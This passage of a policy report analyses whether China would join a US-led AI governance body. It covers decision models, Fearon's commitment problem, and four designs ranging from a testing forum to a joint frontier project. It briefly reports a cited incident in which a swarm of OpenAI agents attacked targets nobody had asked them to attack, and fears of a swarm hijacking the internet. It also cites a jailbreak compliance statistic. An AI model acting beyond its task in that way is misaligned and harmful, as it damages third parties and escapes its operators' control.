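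The theories based on outside options explain China's decisions on the WTO, Galileo and the arms talks fairly well. Status better explains its decision on the test ban and its preference for the G20 over the G8. China probably weighs both, and gives status more weight when the material stakes are small.

### A simple decision rule

Suppose that Chinese leaders join a body when

**B − T − S > A**

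B is the gain from membership. T is the total burden of the terms while they last. S is the loss of status and the domestic political harm, including anger from nationalists and from companies that lose protection. A is the value of the outside option. All four have to be in the same units, which real governments never have.

The numbers below are invented and only show how the rule works. China loses 3 points a year from the inferior terms for ten years, so T is 30. A 2001-type China has a lot to gain and poor alternatives. A 2026-type China gains slightly less, because it can already make much of what the body would provide. It would also lose more status, since it would have to explain a junior seat to WAICO's other members, and it has much better alternatives.

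| | B | T | S | B − T − S | A | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001-type China | 100 | 30 | 10 | 60 | 20 | Join |
| 2026-type China | 90 | 30 | 20 | 40 | 65 | Stay out |
| 2026-type, with the 2001 gain | 100 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 65 | Stay out |
| 2026-type, with the 2001 status cost | 90 | 30 | 10 | 50 | 65 | Stay out |
| 2026-type, with the 2001 outside option | 90 | 30 | 20 | 40 | 20 | Join |
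| 2026-type, terms expire after three years | 90 | 9 | 20 | 61 | 65 | Stay out |
| 2026-type, three-year terms and the 2001 status cost | 90 | 9 | 10 | 71 | 65 | Join |

Of the three 2001 values, only the outside option changes the 2026-type China's answer by itself. Conversely, a 2001-type China with an outside option of 65 would stay out. With these numbers, neither a more respectful title nor a shorter transition would be enough alone, but the two together would be.

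Washington can try to make acceptance more likely by lowering A or improving the offer. Export controls lower A if they keep Chinese companies behind. But they could also raise S, because joining would look like giving in, and they could raise A in the long run by pushing China to build its own chips. The entente strategy depends on the first effect being larger than the other two.

The example spreads the loss from the terms evenly over ten years. If the early years matter most, as they may in AI, the first three might account for 24 of the 30 points. Three-year terms would then reduce T only to 24, and the last row would come to 56, so China would stay out after all.

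The rule also treats China as a single decision-maker with stable preferences. Zhu Rongji wanted the WTO's help with his reforms, so for him part of T belonged in B, but for the ministries that opposed him it belonged in S. A Chinese leader who wanted to rein in the country's AI companies might likewise count foreign testing rules as a gain.

### The commitment problem

The rule so far assumes that China will get everything it is promised. If it might not, the gain has to be multiplied by the chance that the other side keeps its word. Suppose that if the promise were broken, China would lose all of B but still bear all the other costs. The 2001-type China would still join if it thought the promise more than 60 percent likely to hold. The 2026-type China that got the better offer in the last row would need more than 93 percent, because it has better alternatives to joining.

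Good intentions don't remove the doubt. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the standard explanation, shows how two states can fight even when both know of a deal that would leave each better off. His argument requires only that one state is getting stronger and that nobody can enforce the deal, so it holds even without greed, misunderstanding or uncertainty about motives.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two states divide a prize worth 1 point a year. Each values a point next year at 90 percent of a point this year, so the prize is worth 10 points in total. The declining state has a 60 percent chance of winning a war now, but only 30 percent from next year on. Each side would lose 1 point by fighting, and the winner would keep the whole prize.

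1. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 points.
2. If it waits, a war next year would be worth only 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 points. The rising state can therefore offer it 0.2 a year from then on, which is also worth 2 in total, and it will have to agree.
3. Even if the rising state hands over the entire prize this year, waiting is worth only 1 + (0.2 × 9) = 2.8 points. The declining state fights.

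A permanent split of 55 to 45 in the declining state's favor would give it 5.5 points and the rising state 4.5. Both would do better than in a war, which is worth 5 points to the declining state and 3 to the rising one. But the rising state can't bind itself to accept 45 percent once it is strong enough to get 80.

In Fearon's general form, the declining state attacks when δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning before and after its rise, c is what war costs the declining state, and δ is the weight on next year relative to this one. In the example, the left side is 0.23 and the right side is 0.01. The size and speed of the shift in power matter most, which is why the forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that commitment problems add to the risk of a preemptive war before one country develops superintelligence.

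Fear of decline can lead a government to go to war, and it may also lead one to take the much less drastic step of staying out of an AI body. Both sides can have this fear. Beijing may expect American companies to pull further ahead, while Washington may expect China to catch up with the help of shared chips. *The Role of Rivals in International Organizations* (Carnegie 2024) describes a similar fear among existing members, who worry that a rival will reform to get in and then backslide. If membership was the main reward, they have few incentives or threats left once the rival has joined.

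The problem is worse when the thing being divided is a source of power. Powell (2006) found the same mechanism in bargaining over issues that affect future bargaining power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis. Advanced chips and frontier models are also sources of power, so Washington would find them hardest to promise.

### Why expiry dates and vetoes help

With an automatic expiry date, China doesn't have to trust anyone to lift the worst terms of its membership. An expiry date also suits a country that expects to grow. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* (2010) argues that a rising state gives up the chance of better terms later when it locks itself into an agreement. It will therefore often ask for a larger share of the benefits or an easier way out, such as a withdrawal clause or an end date.

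Short agreements may also be easier to reach because states have less to gain by holding out for better terms. Fearon's later article, *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), shows that caring more about the future makes a deal easier to enforce but can also lead states to bargain harder and delay. Holding out for years is worthwhile if a bad clause would last for decades, but may not be if it would end in three years.

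Governments do seem to use time limits in this way. Koremenos's *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005) tested a random sample of agreements from all four major areas of international relations and found that fixed durations were more common when states were less sure of the future, which is an argument for short terms in AI. But her earlier *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) points out that renegotiation is less useful when members can't tell what an agreement has achieved. If three years passed without a serious AI accident, members might not know whether the rules had worked or they had just been lucky.

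The wording of the date for ending junior membership also matters. *The New WTO Law of Market Economy Status for China* (2018) describes the promise about China's status after 15 years as arguably better treatment than other WTO members get, yet China still didn't receive the equality it expected. Beijing would now probably insist on a fixed date. Washington would probably insist on a condition it could judge for itself, because a fixed date might release China from junior membership just as it became strong enough to do without the body.

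A veto protects China against a different danger, that the stronger members will rewrite the terms after it has joined. In Fearon's example, the rising state gains by demanding a new split. If the rules can't change without the weaker party's consent, a stronger party that wants new terms has to break the rules openly or leave, and either may hurt its standing with the other members. China has this protection in ITER.

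However, a veto can't make a government deliver what it has decided to withhold. A member can also use one to obstruct the institution, as Washington did when it blocked the appointment of WTO judges. If a US-led body gave both countries a veto, joining would be safer for each, but either could paralyze the body more easily.

Another remedy Fearon mentions is for a rising state to give away some of its new strength, which may benefit it, as European powers once did when they let their rivals take compensating territory. The closest equivalent in AI would be for Washington to deliver part of Beijing's gain in advance. Washington can switch off access to a model on an American server much more easily than it can take back chips already installed in a Chinese data center. But early delivery would reassure Beijing by increasing Washington's risk. The two would probably have to trade in small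 installments, so that neither ever got far enough ahead to gain much by cheating.

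## Four possible designs of a US-led AI body and China's likely answer

The less China can do for itself, the more a US-led body can ask in return for membership. At the end of 2026, China's best models are a few months behind the best American ones, but the country makes only a small share of the chips it needs to train and run them. Beijing would therefore probably judge a body that supplied chips quite differently from one that wrote testing standards.

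### What China can do on its own

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by counting the days since a closed model on public sale first reached an open-weight model's score. On December 3 the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when Moonshot released the weights on November 4. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so a single measurement depends a lot on timing. According to the research group Epoch AI, the best open models have trailed by an average of four months since January. In October, Epoch put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

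Both measures leave out unreleased models. Raschka points out that American labs may have reached these scores earlier in private. Chinese labs also seem to be withholding more of their best models, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for keeping China well behind. The real gap could be wider or narrower than the published one.

The chip gap is much larger. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei produces 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Chinese chipmakers lack the most advanced lithography machines and can't make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and campaigns for tighter export controls, so it has an interest in showing that controls work. But the Chinese executives it cites also call computing power a main constraint.

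Americans and Chinese disagree about how China stays so close with so few chips of its own. Anthropic credits Chinese talent, but also distillation (training a model on a better model's outputs) and loopholes in the export controls. Moonshot says that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, improved mainly through original design. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) adds that K3.1 Pro appeared after American companies had strengthened their defenses against distillation. That weakens the American explanation but doesn't refute it, since Moonshot could have used data it collected earlier. If China's progress does depend on American chips and models, Washington can still put China at a disadvantage for staying out of the body.

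Anthropic lists cheap energy, plentiful data and world-class researchers among China's other strengths. China can also offer other countries good models at low prices. Kimi K3.1 Pro cost half as much to use as Claude Opus 5.5, the only model that outscored it on a widely used index in October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). After Washington restricted two of Anthropic's models in June, a former Commerce Department official predicted that much of the world would lean toward Chinese open models (Axios, *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*).

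China can therefore do without American standards and, for now, without American models. Advanced chips would be the hardest thing for it to replace.

### Four offers

The percentages below are rough estimates of the chance that China would join as a junior member if the United States made a formal offer in 2027.

| Design | What China would gain | What it would expose | Nearest precedent | Likely answer | Chance of joining |
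|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum for testing standards | A voice in rules its exporters may have to meet | Test results and some methods | Arctic Council observer seat | Probably yes | 60% |
| Inspectorate for large training runs | Assurance about American labs | Chip stocks and training methods | Three-way arms limits | No | 5% |
| Club for chips and model access | Computing power | Its models, and its dependence on American licenses | WTO | Probably no | 20% |
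| Joint frontier project | American training methods | Its own best methods | Galileo and ITER | No | 5% |

The two 5 percent estimates are the firmest, because those designs would require the most from China in the areas it most wants to keep secret. The chip club estimate is the least certain, because it depends on how many chips Washington would guarantee.

### A forum for testing standards

OpenAI's September plan is the closest real proposal to this design. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, suggests what such a forum might test. It proposes that qualified third parties examine models above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The proposal is written mainly for the United States and would let the government block a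 dangerous model. An international forum could write the tests and let each country decide whether to block a model.

China would reveal fairly little by joining, because anyone can already download and test its open models. According to Anthropic, the US government's testing center, CAISI, found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for American reference models. Chinese companies would face such comparisons even if China stayed out of a forum, but joining would let Chinese experts challenge the methods.

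The same result shows why Beijing might distrust a forum that CAISI ran. *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026) asked whether Beijing would be happy to let the United States define global standards. Beijing probably wouldn't, but it has accepted minor seats in bodies whose members ask little of it, and it would rather dispute a standard as a member than comply with one it had no part in writing. The main reason to doubt that it would join is that China has tended not to endorse AI texts once they become specific, and testing standards must be specific to be useful.

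### An inspectorate for large training runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a very strict version of this design. The agreement would cap the size of training runs, measured in arithmetic operations, and enforce the cap by tracking chips and checking how they are used. It would also ban research that leads toward superintelligence. But the United States and China would lead the coalition together, so China would not be a junior member.

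A body run by Washington alone would almost certainly fail. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not agree to slow down if the deal keeps it permanently in second place. It wants the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. Beijing could respond with its own threat. According to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, China has reduced its dependence on the American market since its earlier trade deal with Trump and has shown that it will withhold critical minerals and magnets.

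Chinese advisers may also remember the nuclear precedent differently from Americans. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American visitor recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that the superpowers took more than a decade to build toward nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This is one anonymous remark, but it fits Beijing's worry about locking in a gap while China is behind.

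China has a reason to want some form of inspection. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. Chinese computers would be among the victims, so Beijing has a stake in what happens inside American labs.

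Some prominent Chinese scientists support strict oversight. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose signatories have included the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao. In one statement, the signatories ask developers to show regulators, even during training, that their most advanced models will not cross agreed red lines, but they don't say that the regulators should be foreign. If both countries ran the inspectorate jointly and inspectors had the same rights in each, the chance of Chinese membership might rise to about 30 percent.

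### A club that trades chips for obedience

Under this design, members would get advanced chips and access to frontier models if they followed rules on testing and release, much as in Altman's forum. It is the only one of the four designs that offers China something it badly lacks. China accepted heavy obligations to join the WTO in return for a large material gain, and it might do the same here.

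But Washington already sells some of these chips without asking for safety rules in return. In May 2026 the Commerce Department approved sales of the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful chip, to ten large Chinese technology companies, according to AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'*. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* accuses the administration of "auctioning access to the highest bidder". China has less reason to accept rules in exchange for chips if it can simply buy them. The club would become attractive only if Washington stopped selling to non-members or offered members much better chips.

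Beijing may also not want to depend on American supplies. Chinese companies and the Chinese government want different things. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of getting American chips "huge, really huge", according to Anthropic. But the government, which would decide whether to join, wants a domestic chip industry, and imported chips take customers away from Huawei. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) therefore oversimplified in claiming that China didn't want the chips on offer.

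Model access would be a smaller attraction, and American companies might resist providing it. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that Anthropic, a leading American lab, refuses service in China and to companies anywhere that are majority-owned by Chinese entities. Chhabra also called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic thus opposes giving China the chips that would make this club worth joining.

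### A joint frontier project

In a joint project, governments would train the most capable models together in shared data centers. China accepted something similar with ITER, the international fusion project, from which no member expected a quick advantage. But a new AI training method can put a company ahead within months, and armed forces may be able to use it almost as quickly.

American labs also work closely with US intelligence. In June, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* described reports that Anthropic had embedded engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. Neither Washington nor Beijing would want the other's researchers working beside people who do that work.

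As a junior partner, China would have to reveal its best methods without control over how others used them. It would almost certainly keep its own labs running, as it kept working on BeiDou during the Galileo partnership, and might reserve its best work for them. Even on equal terms, the chance that it would join is probably no more than 15 percent. China could much more easily accept a project limited to research on keeping AI under control, because the members could publish nearly everything.

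### What Chinese officials and scholars say

Chinese scholars have objected more to Western control over writing AI rules than to having them. *Can't leave China out of AI* (Li and Li, 2024) argues that China stayed out of the network of AI safety institutes to keep its distance from Western efforts to set global norms while those norms were still forming, not because it was indifferent to safety. Li and Li describe China as "no longer just a follower of international rules" and insist that others must not exclude it from writing them. By that reasoning, Beijing should refuse rules that are already written but might accept an invitation to help write them.

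Chinese officials talk about AI in terms of equality. In June 2026 the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called for an "open, equal-footed, just, and non-discriminatory" environment for AI, according to Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026). In the same article the economist Liu Gang said that Chinese and American companies still cooperate on models, robotics and open-source software. People's Daily Online's *AI for good* (2026) criticized some American institutions, companies and politicians for "deliberately erecting barriers to cooperation" even after the two presidents had agreed to talk.

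A position paper that China took to the UN in July goes further, saying that countries have the right to choose their own path of technological development, according to The Next Web. That right would be hard to reconcile with a foreign inspector who could stop a Chinese training run, unless China had agreed to a system that gave inspectors the same power over American labs.

When Amodei called in September for continued limits on chip exports to China, China's foreign ministry warned against fear-mongering and confrontation, according to *China Pushes Back Against Anthropic CEO's Call to Curb Its AI* (2026). Beijing also argued that no single nation or company could find effective solutions alone and backed a UN-led framework (Free Press Journal's *China Calls For Global AI Governance Framework* (2026)). *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a reader's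 letter in The Straits Times, called it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei had labeled the country a "grave danger". Yet Beijing agreed to a regular AI dialogue with Washington within days of that letter. Beijing apparently treats a chief executive's rhetoric as separate from an offer by the US government.

These statements are weak evidence of how China would answer a real offer. They come from officials or state-controlled outlets, and a Chinese scholar who favored a junior seat would have little to gain by saying so in public. None responds to specific membership terms.

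### Whether Beijing would believe Washington

The second Trump administration has repeatedly changed direction on chip exports. It banned sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, and then allowed them, as Transformer's *Donald Trump is making Chinese AI great again* recounts. It later approved the stronger H200, then tightened its limits again in November 2026. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* called the H20 licenses a sharp break with Biden's controls, which had greatly sped up China's drive for self-reliance. A Chinese planner who built data centers around American chips would be counting on the next policy change to be favorable.

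The June cut-off of two Anthropic models, which also affected allies, is a more direct warning for any body that promises model access. Li (2026), in *G7 AI fight moves to who controls frontier model access*, wrote that the G7's debate had moved from safety pledges to who may use the most powerful systems and whether governments can switch them off. A United Arab Emirates official told Axios it was too early to tell what such decisions would mean for American technology abroad. If a partner is that cautious, China would trust an American promise much less.

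American law isn't a dependable guarantee either. Congress passed a law requiring the Chinese company ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's US business or face a ban, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it. The White House then pursued a deal that, according to CNAS (2025), would let ByteDance keep a significant stake. China benefited that time, but a president who can soften a law against a Chinese company could also ignore one that protected China's access to chips.

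Washington could make its promises more believable by offering rewards that it can't easily take back, such as chips delivered in advance or published safety methods. Safety methods are the easiest reward to promise credibly without much risk, but China would value them less than chips.

### Whether Congress would let China in

A treaty would need the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, and any agreement that gave China a role in inspecting American companies would be very unlikely to get them. The president could create a testing forum without a treaty and staff it from CAISI, but Congress controls CAISI's budget and could bar it from spending money on work with China, as the Wolf Amendment did with NASA.

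Congress would probably tolerate a Chinese delegation in a low-budget standards forum, particularly if the president wanted it there, but would probably refuse to fund a joint project. A 2024 Senate bill, quoted by Wasil and Durgin, called for officials to seek AI alliances with "like-minded" countries and to make sure that members protected research and intellectual property. Few in Congress would say that China meets either condition.

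The chip club falls in between. The Commerce Department can already license sales, but Congress could pass a law to stop them or attach conditions that China would reject. After its long wait for Congress to approve the IMF reform, Beijing would have reason to ask for the chips before carrying out its own duties.

### If the gap closes or becomes very wide

If Chinese models catch up, Beijing will gain little from access to American ones and will have even less reason to accept a lower rank. The chance that it would join the chip club might fall to 10 percent. But a joint arrangement would become more likely, because a dangerous Chinese model would then be as capable as an American one, giving Washington more reason to offer equal terms.

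Automated AI research could widen the gap instead. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors. When progress speeds up, a country that stays the same number of months behind falls further behind in ability. If progress became three times as fast, a country three months behind would be as far behind in ability as a country nine months behind was at the old pace.

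China's shortage of chips would also hold it back more, because automated researchers run on chips. Anthropic argues that an advantage in computing power leads to better methods and then to a lasting lead. It thinks that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that talks with China about safety work best when the American lead is large.

A very wide gap would worsen China's alternatives, so in principle China should accept worse terms. But the gap would also make American promises less believable, since a country that far ahead would need China's cooperation less every month. Beijing might conclude that joining late would bring it only what Washington chose to give. It could instead withhold minerals, try to steal models, or put everything into catching up. The chance that China would join the chip club might rise to 35 percent, but only if Chinese leaders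 believed that the gap was real and would last. They could fail to notice the gap until it was already large, because the strongest American models may be private.

### Amodei's offer and Tegmark's objection

Amodei argues for a strong coalition on the grounds that democracies with a secure lead can take time over safety and share cures and economic growth with rivals while giving up little. *We Must Pace the Frontier* adds restraint to this plan in three steps. AI companies would first admit outside evaluators, then companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the speed of progress, and finally democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei says the steps need not come strictly in that order.

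Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, answered the original version in his October 2024 essay "The Hopium Wars". He argued that nobody knows how to control AI much smarter than people, so no country will be able to control it, including the one that builds it first. He also expected that if the West tried to win, China would race too and both would neglect safety. He proposed that the United States and China each impose binding safety standards on their own companies, out of self-interest, and then press other countries to do the same.

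In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) raises a similar problem with Amodei's newer essay. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances, it is unclear why the United States would still control it. Bauschard does accept Amodei's view that the United States can't simply stop while China continues.

The two positions are closer than they were in 2024. Amodei now wants to slow down and takes loss of control seriously, so the main difference is whether the democracies should secure their lead before they deal with China. Tegmark's plan is weak on verification, because each government could suspect the other of enforcing its standards loosely. Amodei's plan has a commitment problem, because China would have to trust a coalition that would share its gains only after China could no longer compete with it.

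Tegmark's order would be easier for Beijing to accept because it requires no junior membership. The September agreement on a dialogue and an incident channel fits Tegmark's approach better than Amodei's, but its duties are too light to show that China would accept binding standards.

### Terms that would make acceptance more likely

Five changes would help most, and each has a cost for the United States and its allies.

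| Change | Why Beijing would value it | What it would cost the founders |
|---|---|---|
| A part in drafting | It could remove the worst clauses before anyone signs | A slower start and probably weaker rules |
| A veto on core matters | Nobody could add duties after it joined | China could block changes that the others wanted |
| Expiry dates | It would not need anyone's consent to reach equality | They would lose leverage on a fixed day, whatever China had done |
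| Equal inspection | It would learn about American labs and avoid a humiliating comparison | American companies would have to open up too |
| A UN link | It could defend its membership to WAICO's other members | More delay, and a dispute with the White House over global governance |

Giving China a part in drafting is probably the best concession. It answers Li and Li's complaint, and the founders give up little if they invite China before they have settled the text. A veto would be safer if it covered only new duties, amendments and the admission of members. If it also covered findings about particular models, either government could use it to protect its own companies from a bad test result.

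Any transition period would have to be short. Beijing might tolerate two years, provided the end date was fixed and did not depend on Washington's view of China's conduct.

Equal inspection would matter most if the body were an inspectorate, and it would burden American companies the most. Anthropic has committed to giving outside evaluators such as METR access similar to an employee's. An international body could ask labs in both countries to admit teams from third countries on the same terms. Companies that work with intelligence agencies would object and might need to keep that work at separate sites, which would leave a gap in the inspections.

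The UN link could be fairly light. Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* calls for a UN General Assembly process on verification and a certifying body whose legitimacy extends beyond any single coalition. Since WAICO is also outside the UN, a yearly report to the General Assembly might satisfy Beijing, and would be easier for Washington to accept than a UN agency.

With all five changes, the chance of China joining might rise to about 85 percent for the testing forum, 45 percent for the chip club, 30 percent for the inspectorate and 15 percent for the joint project. The United States could still host and chair such a body, but it could no longer set the rules alone.
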